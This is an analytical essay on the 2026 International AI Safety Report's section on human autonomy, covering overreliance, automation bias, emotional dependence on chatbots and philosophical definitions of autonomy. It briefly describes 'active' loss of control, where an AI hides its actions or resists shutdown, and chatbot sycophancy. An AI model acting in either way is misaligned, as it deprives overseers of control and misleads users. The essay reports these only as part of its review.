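# Human autonomy, overreliance and cognitive dependence in the 2026 International AI Safety Report

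## The 2026 report and its section on autonomy

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how people can manage those risks. A large international group of researchers writes it, mainly for governments. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. In section 2.3.2, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss "risks to human autonomy". By autonomy they mean, roughly, a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to govern their actions accordingly. They worry that people who rely on AI to think, make decisions or keep them company may lose some of that capacity.

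When the report appeared, almost a billion people were using chatbots and similar systems in daily life to draft letters, look things up, do homework or chat. Bengio and colleagues devote seven of the main text's nearly 150 pages to risks to human autonomy. They class these as systemic risks, which result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and place them next to effects on the labour market.

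### Mandate and authorship

The report originated at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries there agreed to support a joint review of research on "frontier AI", meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, to chair it. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited Bengio and the other writers to summarising the best existing research, without producing new material or making policy or regulatory recommendations.

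The second edition is still barred from making recommendations. The other rule is slightly looser, since the writers worked with outside bodies to develop forecasts and scenarios of AI progress. The section on autonomy includes no such material and relies entirely on published work. It gives a minister deciding whether to keep chatbots out of classrooms reasons for concern and for caution about the evidence, but no advice. Its value therefore depends on the studies it cites and on how accurately the writers describe them.

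More than 100 experts contributed to the report. A team of over 30 wrote the text, led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. An Expert Advisory Panel nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations gave technical feedback. Senior academics, civil society groups and companies also commented on a draft. The companies included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose chatbots are mentioned in the autonomy section. The writers had full discretion over the content, including which comments to adopt.

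The British government also commissioned this edition, and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026). According to a disclaimer at the front, the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it or of any individual contributor, including Bengio. The United States attended the Bletchley summit but has no nominee on the 2026 panel, although many of the writers work at American universities.

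### Scope and sources

The whole report is about general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Examples include chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators and AI agents. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one job or a few similar ones, such as playing chess or telling animal species apart. The distinction matters for autonomy because some of the evidence in section 2.3.2 comes from outside general-purpose AI, including evidence on aids that help doctors find tumours and on older automated aviation systems that involve no AI. Whether a finding about a single-purpose aid applies to a chatbot has to be judged case by case.

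Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging risks", risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leave wider social concerns largely to other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel on AI. The two efforts overlap, however. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, and one of the seven domains in its preliminary report, released in July 2026, covered "cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

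The review responds to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which AI changes quickly but evidence about its effects on people arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Suppose it takes five years to find out whether pupils who grow up with chatbots reason less well as a result. An education ministry that waits for the answer will have let five years of pupils through, while one that bans chatbots now may take away a useful tutor over a groundless fear. By then the chatbots will have changed, so even a clear answer will partly concern products that nobody uses any more. The UN panel describes a similar problem, though in Xinhua's account it stresses only the danger of waiting too long.

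The evidence in the report dates from before December 2025. This cut-off matters because the subject is so young. Section 2.3.2 adds 68 entries to the reference list, and nearly half are from 2025, so much of the research was only months old when the report was written. The report does not cover later studies or studies of newer chatbots.

An asterisk in the reference list marks papers that were published by a for-profit AI company or have more than half of their authors at such a company. Only two of the 68 new entries have an asterisk: a Microsoft review of research on overreliance (accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the user could have known or checked) and an OpenAI post about sensitive conversations with ChatGPT. A third source with an asterisk, on what people use ChatGPT for, was first cited in an earlier chapter.

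The count understates how much the section depends on the companies. Its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of emotional attachment, or of an acute mental health crisis, come from OpenAI, which holds the conversations. Bengio and colleagues complain that outside researchers have little access to such data. The threshold of one half also leaves some ties unmarked, since a paper with four company employees among its eleven authors gets no asterisk unless the company published it.

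### What section 2.3.2 contains

The section opens with a box of "key information" with five points, which many busy readers will take as the whole section. It then defines autonomy and shows a diagram of its parts. The body that follows has three blocks.

The first block, on decision-making competence, covers critical thinking, the loss of skills, and automation bias, which is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The second, on self-regulation and wellbeing, covers emotional dependence on chatbots, users with existing mental health problems, and the use of chatbots in mental health care. A separate box covers AI companions, which are chatbots designed to engage users emotionally, often as a friend or partner. The third block, on information environments, is by far the shortest and covers the quality of the information that reaches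 people through AI. Deliberate manipulation is covered in an earlier section of the same chapter.

The section ends with four short parts, a pattern that recurs through the report. "Updates" lists what has changed since the first edition of January 2025, chiefly the rapid growth of AI companions. "Mitigations" collects proposals such as teaching AI literacy or running "reliance drills", in which an organisation checks whether its staff depend too much on an AI system. Bengio and colleagues object that people often delegate work to AI because it is convenient, so a measure that makes them do the work themselves also removes some of the benefit. Under "evidence gaps", they acknowledge that researchers have no agreed definition of autonomy in dealings with AI and few studies that follow users for long. "Challenges for policymakers" covers the difficulty of distinguishing a temporary adjustment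 to a new tool from a lasting change, especially in children.

According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, regularly delegating mental work to AI may weaken critical thinking and memory, and professionals may lose some of their unaided skill after a few months of AI support. People tend to leave wrong AI suggestions uncorrected, especially when correcting them takes effort. A small share of users show signs of emotional dependence on chatbots. Some studies of AI companions find more loneliness among heavy users, while others find less loneliness or no measurable effect. Chatbots might amplify delusions in already vulnerable people, but there is no clear evidence that using them causes any particular mental illness. Specialist chatbots can help with milder symptoms. AI makes difficult subjects easier to understand, but it also spreads errors and gives answers that flatter the user's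 views.

Almost all of these statements contain "may", "some" or "might", but such hedges become less frequent toward the front of the report. The executive summary has only three sentences on autonomy. It mentions users of AI companions who show increased loneliness but omits the studies in which loneliness fell.

### Kinds of study and what they can show

How strongly each finding supports a conclusion depends on the kind of study behind it. One hypothetical example can illustrate all the relevant kinds. Suppose a language school has 200 students and a chatbot that helps them write essays. The head of the school wants to know whether using the chatbot makes students worse at writing on their own.

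The most direct way to find out is a randomised trial. The head teacher tosses a coin for each student. Those who get heads use the chatbot for a term, the others do without, and at the end everyone writes an essay unaided. Because the coin decided the groups, talented, lazy and anxious students should be spread about evenly over both. Suppose the chatbot group averages 68 marks out of 100 and the other group 72. If that gap is larger than luck in the coin tosses would plausibly produce, the chatbot caused it.

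Randomisation protects only the comparison between groups the coin assigned. If all 200 students get the chatbot and the coin decides only whether it talks or types, the head can learn whether voice or text is worse for writing. But if she compares students who used the chatbot for hours with students who hardly touched it, she is comparing students who chose how much to use it. That comparison is not randomised, even though the title of her study includes the word "randomised". Trials also tend to be short, and a term may be too short for a skill to fade.

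Researchers often can't randomly assign people to use a tool or go without it, because the tool is already in use. They can instead run an observational before-and-after study. For example, a school head would compare unaided essays from the months before a chatbot arrived with unaided essays from the months after, and might find that the average fell from 72 to 68. This evidence comes from real life rather than a laboratory, which is a strength, but other things may have changed in the same months. The later topics may have been harder, or a good teacher may have left. Data from a second school that never introduced the chatbot would help, since a similar fall there would point to some other cause. The finding about doctors' ability to detect tumours rests on a before-and-after study.

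A cross-sectional survey is easier still. On a single day, the head asks all 200 students how much they use the chatbot and measures how well they write. It would be even easier to have them rate their own writing, but that would only measure how well they think they write. In this example, heavy users write worse. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a self-assessment of critical thinking. Such a result can look like a sign of harm.

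But the same result could appear even if the chatbot did no harm. Suppose that 40 of the 200 students were weak writers before the chatbot existed. Weak writers have more use for help, so 30 of them use it daily, compared with 40 of the other 160 students. Weak writers then make up 43 per cent of the 70 daily users, but only about 8 per cent of the remaining 130 students. The correlation is strong because weak writing led to daily use, even though the chatbot has not changed anyone's writing. A third factor could also produce the pattern. Students with evening jobs, for example, may have less time to practise and more reason to take short cuts.

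Separating these possibilities requires knowing what came first. In a longitudinal study, the head tests the same students in September, January and June and records their chatbot use each time. She can then check whether, among students who wrote equally well in September, the heavier users had fallen behind by June. She can also check whether students with poor marks in September use the chatbot more in January. Both can be true at once, with heavier use leading to poorer writing and poorer writing leading to heavier use. Third factors such as the evening jobs can still affect the results unless she measures them or combines the longitudinal study with an experiment that randomly assigns who gets the chatbot.

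The same reasoning applies to loneliness and distress, where the direction of cause is even harder to guess. A companion chatbot might draw people away from their friends, but people with few friends also have more reason to use one. Bengio and colleagues cite research on adolescents that supports the second explanation, finding that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier AI use. They do not treat this as reassuring, because if vulnerable people use chatbots most and are also the most easily harmed by them, chatbot use can still worsen the troubles that led to it.

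## How autonomy came to be classed as a systemic risk

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups by how the harm arises. In malicious use, someone deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster clones a voice to trick a family out of its savings. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in a way that nobody wanted. Systemic risks come from widespread deployment, and can arise even when nobody intends harm and the system works properly. For example, a translator can lose her living because translation software works well and everyone uses it.

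The 2026 edition of the report has only two systemic risks, down from six in each of the two earlier versions. Of the two, only autonomy is new. The earlier versions covered some of what now comes under that heading, but in other chapters and for other reasons.

### Two meanings of "systemic"

In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues warn that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean risks from general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The report's use of the term depends on how the harm arises rather than on its size.

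Suppose a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. A single user might be enough to cause a catastrophe, and that potential for large-scale harm makes the risk systemic under the EU AI Act. Bengio and colleagues would class it as malicious use. Now suppose millions of office workers slowly lose the ability to write a difficult letter by themselves. This is systemic in the report's sense, however mild the loss, because it comes from widespread use. Whether it would also be systemic under the Act depends on how much harm it did.

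The heading is not a judgement of severity, though readers who know the term from the EU could take it as one. Bengio and colleagues say that including a risk does not mean they think it is likely or severe, or that it requires action. They also say that the three groups of risks overlap. Dependence on AI, for example, also comes up in their section on manipulation, under malicious use. That section covers companion products that developers have optimised for engagement and that can foster psychological dependence without anyone intending it.

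### Overreliance in the 2024 interim report

The first version came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit, when Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, presented the interim findings of 75 experts. The full first edition followed in January 2025. These are the systemic risks that had a section of their own in each version:

| Systemic risk | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
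|---|---|---|---|
| Labour market | yes | yes | yes |
| Global divide in AI research and development | yes | yes | no |
| Market concentration and single points of failure | yes | yes | no |
| Environment | yes | yes | no |
| Privacy | yes | yes | no |
| Copyright | yes | yes | no |
| Human autonomy | no | no | yes |

The interim report's chapter on risks mentions overreliance twice, both times under malfunctions. One passage is about products that do less than people expect. Bengio gives the example of GPT-4, which scored around the top 10 per cent on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. Some lawyers used the model in their work because of this result. It produced inaccurate citations, and the lawyers suffered serious professional consequences. GPT-4 also ranked substantially lower on the exam when researchers changed the test conditions or compared it with people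 who had passed at their first attempt.

These lawyers relied on the model too much because they misunderstood what it could do. Better testing and more honest advertising might have prevented this. Their overreliance is a product safety problem and involves no lasting change in the lawyers themselves.

The other passage is in the section on loss of control. Bengio warns that if people rely too heavily on AI agents, they will find it harder to oversee them, and that economic pressure may push automation forward regardless. Overreliance matters in this passage because it weakens human oversight, which Bengio treats elsewhere in the interim report as a safeguard and calls essential for high-stakes decisions. But oversight fails where decisions come too fast or the overseer does not know the subject well enough.

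The chapter on risks does not name automation bias or discuss emotional attachment to chatbots. It treats sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter a user's views at the expense of accuracy, as a training problem, in which developers reward answers that people approve of even though approval is a poor measure of what benefits them. In the glossary, "autonomy" means a machine's ability to act without human oversight. No section is devoted to threats to human autonomy, which appears in the glossary only within the definition of safety, as part of "the protection, wellbeing, and autonomy" of the population.

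Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, asked on the record that future versions of the report assess the effects of generative AI on the information ecosystem, education and democratic processes. The 2026 section on autonomy mentions both information and education, though that may be coincidence.

### Passive loss of control in the 2025 edition

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) again listed loss of control among the malfunctions, and this time it named automation bias there. It defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. In a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

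Most discussion of loss of control concerns the "active" kind, in which an AI system works against the people in charge, for instance by hiding what it is doing or making itself hard to shut down. Somebody may have instructed it to do so, or it may have acquired the tendency by accident. In "passive" loss of control, people hand important decisions to a system and stop meaningfully supervising it, without the system resisting them.

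Bengio describes two ways this could happen. The system's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee meaningfully, or to have a good reason to try. A bank that screens thousands of card payments a second, for example, cannot have a clerk look at each one. Alternatively, people could check the decisions but don't, because they trust the system and nobody requires them to.

Automation bias helps explain the second way, which is easy to underestimate. In a hypothetical benefits office, caseworkers handle 1,000 claims a week with an AI system that recommends approval or refusal. At first they read every file. They disagree with the system 20 times a week and, on a second look, are right in 10 of those cases. After a few months of mostly sound recommendations, they read only the files that look odd. They now disagree five times a week and are right in three of those cases.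 The system still makes 10 mistakes a week, but the caseworkers miss seven of them.

The manager sees only that disagreements have fallen from 20 to five. She concludes that the system has improved and drops the rule that someone must read every file. No one in the office has done anything outrageous, and the figures have seemed to support each step.

Bengio points out that competition can also lead companies or governments to delegate more to AI than they would otherwise choose to. An insurer that is happy to pay people to read claims may switch to AI once a competitor starts settling claims in a minute.

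Bengio says that this concern rests partly on research on automation bias, which documents many cases of people complacently following automated recommendations. That research supports the part of the example in which caseworkers stop reading files, but it does not by itself establish a loss of control as the 2025 edition defines it. The benefits office still has a clear path back, because it could restore the old rule immediately. The path would be much less clear if the experienced caseworkers had retired and their successors had never learned to assess a claim without help. Passive loss of control therefore becomes hard to reverse only when people both trust the system too much and have lost the ability, or the staff, to work without it.

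The passage is only one paragraph long. The rest of the section covers active scenarios because, Bengio says, they are more commonly discussed. He adds that researchers have no standard terms for such distinctions, and that the routes from either kind of loss of control to catastrophe have been described only in broad terms.

When classified this way, automation bias matters because it could weaken society's control over AI systems. The caseworker's own judgement matters only as a safeguard. Emotional dependence does not fit naturally into this classification, because a lonely man who talks to a chatbot every evening has not delegated any important decision to it, and nobody needed him to oversee it. A category that covered both him and the caseworker would have to be broader.

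### The change of scope in 2026

In between, in October 2025, the project published the First Key Update, a shorter paper that added a brief entry on AI companions and linked them to overreliance. The link is loose, because the lawyers with the false citations relied too much on GPT-4 by accepting wrong answers, while a person can depend on a companion that never makes a factual mistake.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues grouped automation bias with emotional dependence and the loss of skills as ways in which a person's autonomy may suffer. Automation bias had previously been a reason to fear losing control of AI. They return to that concern near the end of their section on autonomy, where they mention the argument that people with weaker decision-making skills may oversee AI systems less well in critical sectors.

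The report as a whole was getting narrower at the time. The writers limited it to "emerging risks" after extensive consultation, according to Bengio's foreword. A footnote gives bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics that the previous edition covered and this one does not. The AI divide and market concentration also lost their sections, although the footnote does not mention them. Some of the material on inequality between countries is now in the section on labour markets. In 2024, Bengio had singled out the AI divide and the environment as topics that the next report should treat in more detail, but by 2026 neither had a section.

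To explain the report's new limits, Bengio and colleagues refer to the declaration governments issued at Bletchley. In their summary, it listed misuse, issues of control and cybersecurity among the risks that arise at the frontier, and human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy among AI's broader effects. Autonomy is in neither group. They explain what they removed, but give no reason for including autonomy in the introduction, the statement of scope or the autonomy section. The closest they come is in the autonomy section's list of updates, which includes the rapid growth of companion apps and the accumulating studies of automation bias. These are reasons to cover the subject somewhere, but they don't explain its label or why it is grouped with the labour market.

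The report's writers had also changed. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a think tank, was the lead writer of both earlier versions. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl took over for 2026. Prunkl, a philosopher, published *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* in 2022. The article divides autonomy into authenticity and agency, as the 2026 section does. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who also joined the writers for this edition, co-wrote a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", the idea that people could gradually lose influence over society without any AI seizing it. Richard Moulange, another new writer, co-wrote a paper proposing the reliance drills that the section lists among its mitigations.

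Specialists normally draw on their own field and cite their own work. These ties partly explain the section's vocabulary, but they do not show who proposed the heading or what the others thought of it.

### Whether the classification fits

The report classes the harms in section 2.3.2 as arising at the frontier of AI capabilities, like everything else it covers, and as systemic.

The first is harder to defend. A companion app running on a two-year-old model could still make a lonely user dependent on it. Pupils can let a free chatbot do their homework whether or not it is the best on the market. Some of the cited research does not involve AI at all. The harm in all these cases seems to depend on how many people use a tool and how habitually, and the same is true of several risks that the writers dropped. Chatbots collect private information, for example, because people confide in them every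 day. If privacy is a broad social concern to leave to others, it is not obvious why dependence on the same chatbots is a frontier risk.

One reply is that nobody could depend on these systems until they became good enough. Bengio recalls in the interim report that GPT-2, the leading language model in 2019, could not reliably write a coherent paragraph. Few people would have relied on it for essays or companionship. Dependence may increase as systems improve. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models were more persuasive, and research suggesting that people find an AI's content more persuasive when they interact with the AI for longer and in more personal ways. People can also delegate more tasks to more capable systems.

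This argument is reasonable, but it implies that the risk to autonomy arose with the frontier models of some years ago and now also comes from models far less advanced than today's frontier. A government that took the word "frontier" literally might regulate only the newest and most powerful models, and miss the older ones used in companion apps and homework helpers.

Uncertainty is a better reason to include autonomy. Bengio and colleagues say they concentrate on emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest. By that standard, replacing bias and privacy with autonomy makes some sense. In January 2025, Bengio already counted biased outputs and privacy violations among the well-established harms, whereas studies of AI companions had barely begun. But the standard doesn't explain every choice, since the 2026 edition still covers scams and unreliable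 answers, which were on the same list.

The claim that the harms are systemic holds up better, though it depends on how "systemic" is defined. If one firm replaces its translators with software, wages in the profession hardly move. They fall when most firms do it, so the harm exists only at the level of the whole market. Emotional dependence, a harm to autonomy, is different because a chatbot with a single user could cause it. Widespread use multiplies these separate cases without changing their nature. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users, or roughly a million people, show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

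This satisfies the report's definition, which requires only that the risk result from widespread deployment. A stricter definition might require harms that individuals cannot avoid by behaving sensibly. One possible example is a student who insists on writing her own essays but may have to compete for a university place with classmates who don't. Another is an employee who cannot easily keep in practice without an AI assistant because the firm has built its workflow around one. Bengio and colleagues touch on this when they name the growing pressure to adopt AI as a challenge for policymakers. They observe that the incentive to deploy quickly leaves organisations and governments less opportunity to evaluate the effects. They also raise the possibility that many individual losses of autonomy could together cause wider social effects, but they call this highly speculative. There is therefore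 less evidence that the risk is systemic under the stricter definition than under the report's own.

### Where others file the same harms

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who maintain the AI Risk Repository database, classify these harms under human-computer interaction. One of the two categories in that domain is overreliance and unsafe use, and the other is loss of human agency and autonomy. They put effects on employment in a separate domain with other socioeconomic harms. The UN panel's preliminary report instead groups autonomy with individual flourishing and child safety.

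Because of the panel's choice, both it and the 2026 report cover autonomy. This overlap also weakens one explanation for the report's scope, that its writers left broader social effects to the panel in order to divide the work.

Each heading draws attention to something different. If a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion app for three hours every night, someone who thinks of this as human-computer interaction will look at how the app gets her to return, whether it reminds her that it is software, and what a designer could change. That approach suits harms that arise between one user and one product, as in much of the evidence on companion apps. It is less suited to a student who feels she must use a chatbot because everyone else does, since no change to the chatbot's interface will remove that pressure.

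The UN panel's heading draws attention to the girl's age, sleep and friendships, and to what adults owe her, while the one Bengio and colleagues chose raises the question of how many others are like her and what happens if they grow up this way. Their section mentions children mainly in connection with education, where early use of AI may shape how skills and habits develop. A child protection official might not think to look for her in a chapter on systemic risks, straight after the pages on wages and employment.

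## What the report means by human autonomy

The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines autonomy as self-rule and divides it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means having values and motives that are one's own and not the result of manipulation or deception. Agency means having the opportunity, ability and freedom to enact one's choices. A diagram in the report adds competence, which is the understanding, planning and self-regulation that both depend on.

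A person can lack either authenticity or agency and still have the other. Suppose a father falsely tells his daughter for years that her mother's dying wish was for her to become a doctor. She qualifies, does the job well and meets no obstacles, so she has agency, but she lacks authenticity because her motive came from a lie. Now suppose a hospital porter wants to become a midwife. The ambition is his own, and he has thought about it for a year and drawn up a budget. But the nearest course is 200 miles away and he looks after his mother, so he lacks the opportunity to pursue it, and therefore lacks agency.

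Competence is harder to isolate, because a failure of competence tends to affect the parts of autonomy that depend on it. A man wants to retire at 60, earns enough to do it and has a decent pension scheme open to him. But he doesn't understand how fees reduce his savings, and by the 20th of each month he has spent the money he meant to put aside. Nobody has deceived him or stood in his way, but he has still lost some agency, because the definition of agency includes "ability" and he can't carry out his plan.

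### Where the definition comes from

Prunkl (2022), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, had already used the division into authenticity and agency to distinguish what AI policy documents meant when they called for protecting autonomy. An expert group of the European Commission took autonomy to rule out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation", while other documents called for human control over automated systems. These aims require different laws, since a ban on manipulating voters online does not help a passenger who wants to take over the steering of a driverless car. According to Prunkl, the ban protects authenticity, while control over the car is a matter of agency.

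Bengio and colleagues keep the division but change it in two ways. Prunkl lists a loss of competence among the threats to agency, and suggests that it might occur if people routinely leave medical, financial or social decisions to AI. In the 2026 diagram, competence supports authenticity too. The 2026 definition of authenticity is also narrower, because it mentions only manipulation and deception. Prunkl also excludes "distorting" influences, such as adaptive preference formation, in which people come to want only what is on offer. The philosopher Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Someone whose music app plays her nothing but pop may likewise stop wanting jazz, though nobody has lied to her or set out to change her taste. It is unclear whether her case counts as a loss of authenticity under the 2026 definition.

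John Christman, another philosopher on the reference list, distinguishes autonomy from freedom. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003, revised 2025), describes two families of conditions for autonomy, competence and authenticity. The ability to act without constraints generally counts as freedom instead, so the porter is autonomous but not free under this distinction.

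Catriona Mackenzie's theory, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, does take outside circumstances into account. *Personal autonomy according to Catriona Mackenzie's relational theory of autonomy* presents autonomy as having seven conditions on three axes. Self-determination requires freedom and opportunities. Self-governance requires competence and authenticity. Self-authorisation requires that a person respect herself and hold herself accountable to others, and that others recognise her as entitled to run her own life.

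The first two axes cover roughly what is in the 2026 diagram. The third has no place in it, although it describes something that could plausibly happen to a heavy user of chatbots. A woman might ask a chatbot what to do before she answers a friend, buys a coat or declines an invitation. She knows what she wants, nobody limits her options, and she manages well when the chatbot is down, but she no longer feels entitled to decide. It would be odd to say that her autonomy is intact, even though her authenticity, agency and competence all seem to be.

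Self-Determination Theory, a psychological theory of motivation that Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and closeness to others to thrive. The 2026 International AI Safety Report takes from it the importance of a sense of ownership over one's actions. If two boys practise the same piano scales for half an hour, one because he enjoys it and the other because his father threatens him, only the first will feel that the practice is his own.

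The theory uses "competence" differently, to mean the feeling of being effective at what one does, and treats it as a need separate from autonomy. The man who can't save for his retirement might still feel competent. Ryan also worked with Calvo, Peters and colleagues on applying the theory to AI. Their *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* (2020) warns that the effects of digital experiences on autonomy are neither straightforward nor consistent.

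### Dependence on other people

The sources disagree most about how other people affect a person's autonomy. On one traditional view, the autonomous person is a self-made man who needs nobody, so any dependence reduces autonomy, and a chatbot that someone consults every day is obviously a threat. Feminist philosophers rejected this view, partly because it made caring for others look like a defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes the "relational" theories they developed instead. The report cites a collection of such work, which Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited in 2000, for its basic definition of autonomy.

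In the milder relational theories, relationships are a cause of autonomy. Jennifer Nedelsky writes that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships". A girl learns to make up her own mind because a parent asks what she thinks and a teacher takes the answer seriously. Once she has learned, she could in principle keep the ability even if she lived alone. Other philosophers make social conditions part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana holds that an autonomous person must have real power over the important matters in her life, so a slave is not autonomous even if she is clear-headed and contented.

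Bengio and colleagues adopt the milder view without discussing the other. Citing the philosopher Linda Barclay, they write that supportive relationships can make people more autonomous by giving them confidence and encouraging them to act on their own wishes. Self-Determination Theory is compatible with this, since people can depend on others willingly. They consider AI companions a more ambiguous case.

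One reason for the ambiguity is that confidence can be misplaced. Carolyn McLeod argues that autonomy requires self-trust that a person's actual competence justifies. If a chatbot praises every business plan a user shows it, his confidence will rise even if the plans are bad. A friend who sometimes tells him that a plan is bad may do more for his autonomy.

People can also depend too much on each other. Thomas Hill's example is the Deferential Wife, who willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his career and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. In "procedural" theories, autonomy depends on how someone came by her wishes and whether she endorses them on reflection, so the wife may have to count as autonomous. "Substantive" theories require values such as self-respect, and in some of them a wish to be subservient is never autonomous. Andrea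 Westlund's test is whether a person is prepared to answer for her commitments when challenged. A wife who defers to her husband about the garden because he is a botanist passes this test, but not one who can only report what he would say.

### Wellbeing, skill and manipulation

Autonomy is distinct from wellbeing, though the two often go together, and Calvo and colleagues point to evidence that autonomy is critical to psychological wellness. A woman who leaves a comfortable job in the family firm to start her own business may be miserable for a year while acting on her own values. People can also be happy without autonomy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) recalls the old argument that a happy slave does not need to be freed, and replies that no reward can adequately compensate for a loss of autonomy. That may be too strong. Marilyn Friedman points out that autonomy is not the only value, and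 that people can knowingly rank their own future autonomy below other things they care about.

Bengio and colleagues treat mental health as affecting autonomy indirectly, because it shapes people's capacity to hold accurate beliefs and act on their values. On this view, a chatbot that makes a user sad reduces the user's autonomy only if the sadness affects how they think or what they can do.

Skill is also narrower than competence. Someone who forgets how to bake bread can still understand, plan and control himself. The finding that doctors became worse at detecting tumours without AI is about a skill. Losing that skill would affect the doctors' autonomy if they could no longer judge whether to accept the system's advice, or do work they value when the system was down, but the detection rate alone does not establish either.

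Freedom from manipulation is part of authenticity, but the porter's case shows that a person can have it and still lack autonomy. Because manipulation has its own section, section 2.3.2 covers autonomy unevenly. Its two longer blocks are about competence, and authenticity comes up mainly in the short block on information. Agency gets the least attention. Prunkl's examples of lost agency include a biased algorithm that keeps people from health care and surveillance that restricts basic liberties, but the section mentions only in passing the decisions institutions make about people.

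### Four hard cases

A driver who uses navigation on every journey, even short, familiar ones, might know that she could no longer find the airport without it and be glad to have her mind free for other things. Her goals are her own. She also passes a test of authenticity that Prunkl takes from Christman, because she would not feel alienated from her choice if she reflected on it critically. Her agency has probably grown, since she now drives to towns she used to avoid. Santoni de Sio and Fossa likewise think driving automation can both support and restrict autonomy. The driver has lost a skill and perhaps a little competence in planning routes, which she will regret if her phone dies during a trip.

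Bengio and colleagues describe cognitive offloading, the delegation of mental work to a tool or another person, as "reducing one's own cognitive engagement and therefore ability to act with autonomy". But this doesn't follow from their own definition of autonomy, since the driver thinks less about roads and still governs her life at least as well as before. Offloading reduces autonomy only when people hand over thinking that they need to do themselves to form their own judgements or carry out their plans. Choosing a career usually involves such thinking, while choosing a route rarely does.

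A singer has a growth in her throat. A diagnostic system that is right in 95 out of 100 cases classes it as malignant, while her doctor, who is right in 88, is unsure. She knowingly defers to the more accurate system. No component of her autonomy has suffered so far, because she can explain her choice, which passes Westlund's test, and she remains free to refuse treatment.

But suppose the system also recommends an operation, because it ranks treatments by survival. Five years later, 80 per cent of patients who have the operation are alive, compared with 75 per cent of those who have radiotherapy, which is more likely to spare the voice. If the singer defers to this recommendation as well, the system's ranking may replace her own priorities, and her authenticity suffers unless she really does value the extra five percentage points more than her singing. The system may have more information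 than she does about survival, but not about how much singing matters to her.

Stefan Buijsman and colleagues identify a further problem. People lack reliable signs that a system has failed, which affects their competence. The singer knows that the system is wrong five times in 100, but she cannot tell whether her case is one of the five.

A man who prefers a companion chatbot to his friends is a harder case. He knows it is software and finds it kinder. Under a procedural theory, the content of a preference doesn't make it inauthentic, so his authenticity depends on how he came to have it. If he stopped wanting friends only after they stopped calling, he resembles Elster's fox. If the app drew him in with tricks he would resent if he learned of them, he fails Christman's test. His competence is reduced if he tries to cut down and can't. His agency may shrink too, because friends he has ignored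 for two years may not take him back.

If a theory makes social relations part of autonomy, it could imply that the man isn't autonomous without the right relationships, whatever he thinks about it. Holroyd (2009), in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, objects that such theories can't serve one of the main purposes of the concept, which is to identify people whom others should not override for their own good. Under such a theory, the man would lose that protection because of his solitude, and an official could take away his app without violating his autonomy.

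In *The Autonomous Life*, Garnett proposes another social test, under which people are autonomous to the extent that others find it hard to impose their will on them. By this test, the company that runs a chatbot matters, because it may find it easy to push a man who tells the chatbot everything into a more expensive subscription.

The last case is a writer whose opinion shifts without her noticing. She drafts an article about school uniforms with a chatbot whose suggestions favour them, accepts many of its sentences and ends up in favour herself. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which a chatbot's suggestions moved participants' opinions in this way. Her agency is unharmed, but her authenticity is in question. Under the narrower wording of the 2026 definition, the source of the slant matters. If the company trained the chatbot to promote uniforms, it has manipulated her, but if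 the slant is an accident of the training data, it is less clear that anyone has manipulated or deceived her. Prunkl's "distorting" influences could still cover the accidental case. Her competence also suffers if she has stopped weighing the arguments.

People also pick up opinions from friends and newspapers without noticing, so the fact that she didn't notice the change isn't enough to condemn it. Applying Christman's test would mean showing her how her view changed. She might reply that the chatbot's arguments were good, or she might be dismayed to find that she had agreed with sentences because they saved her typing.

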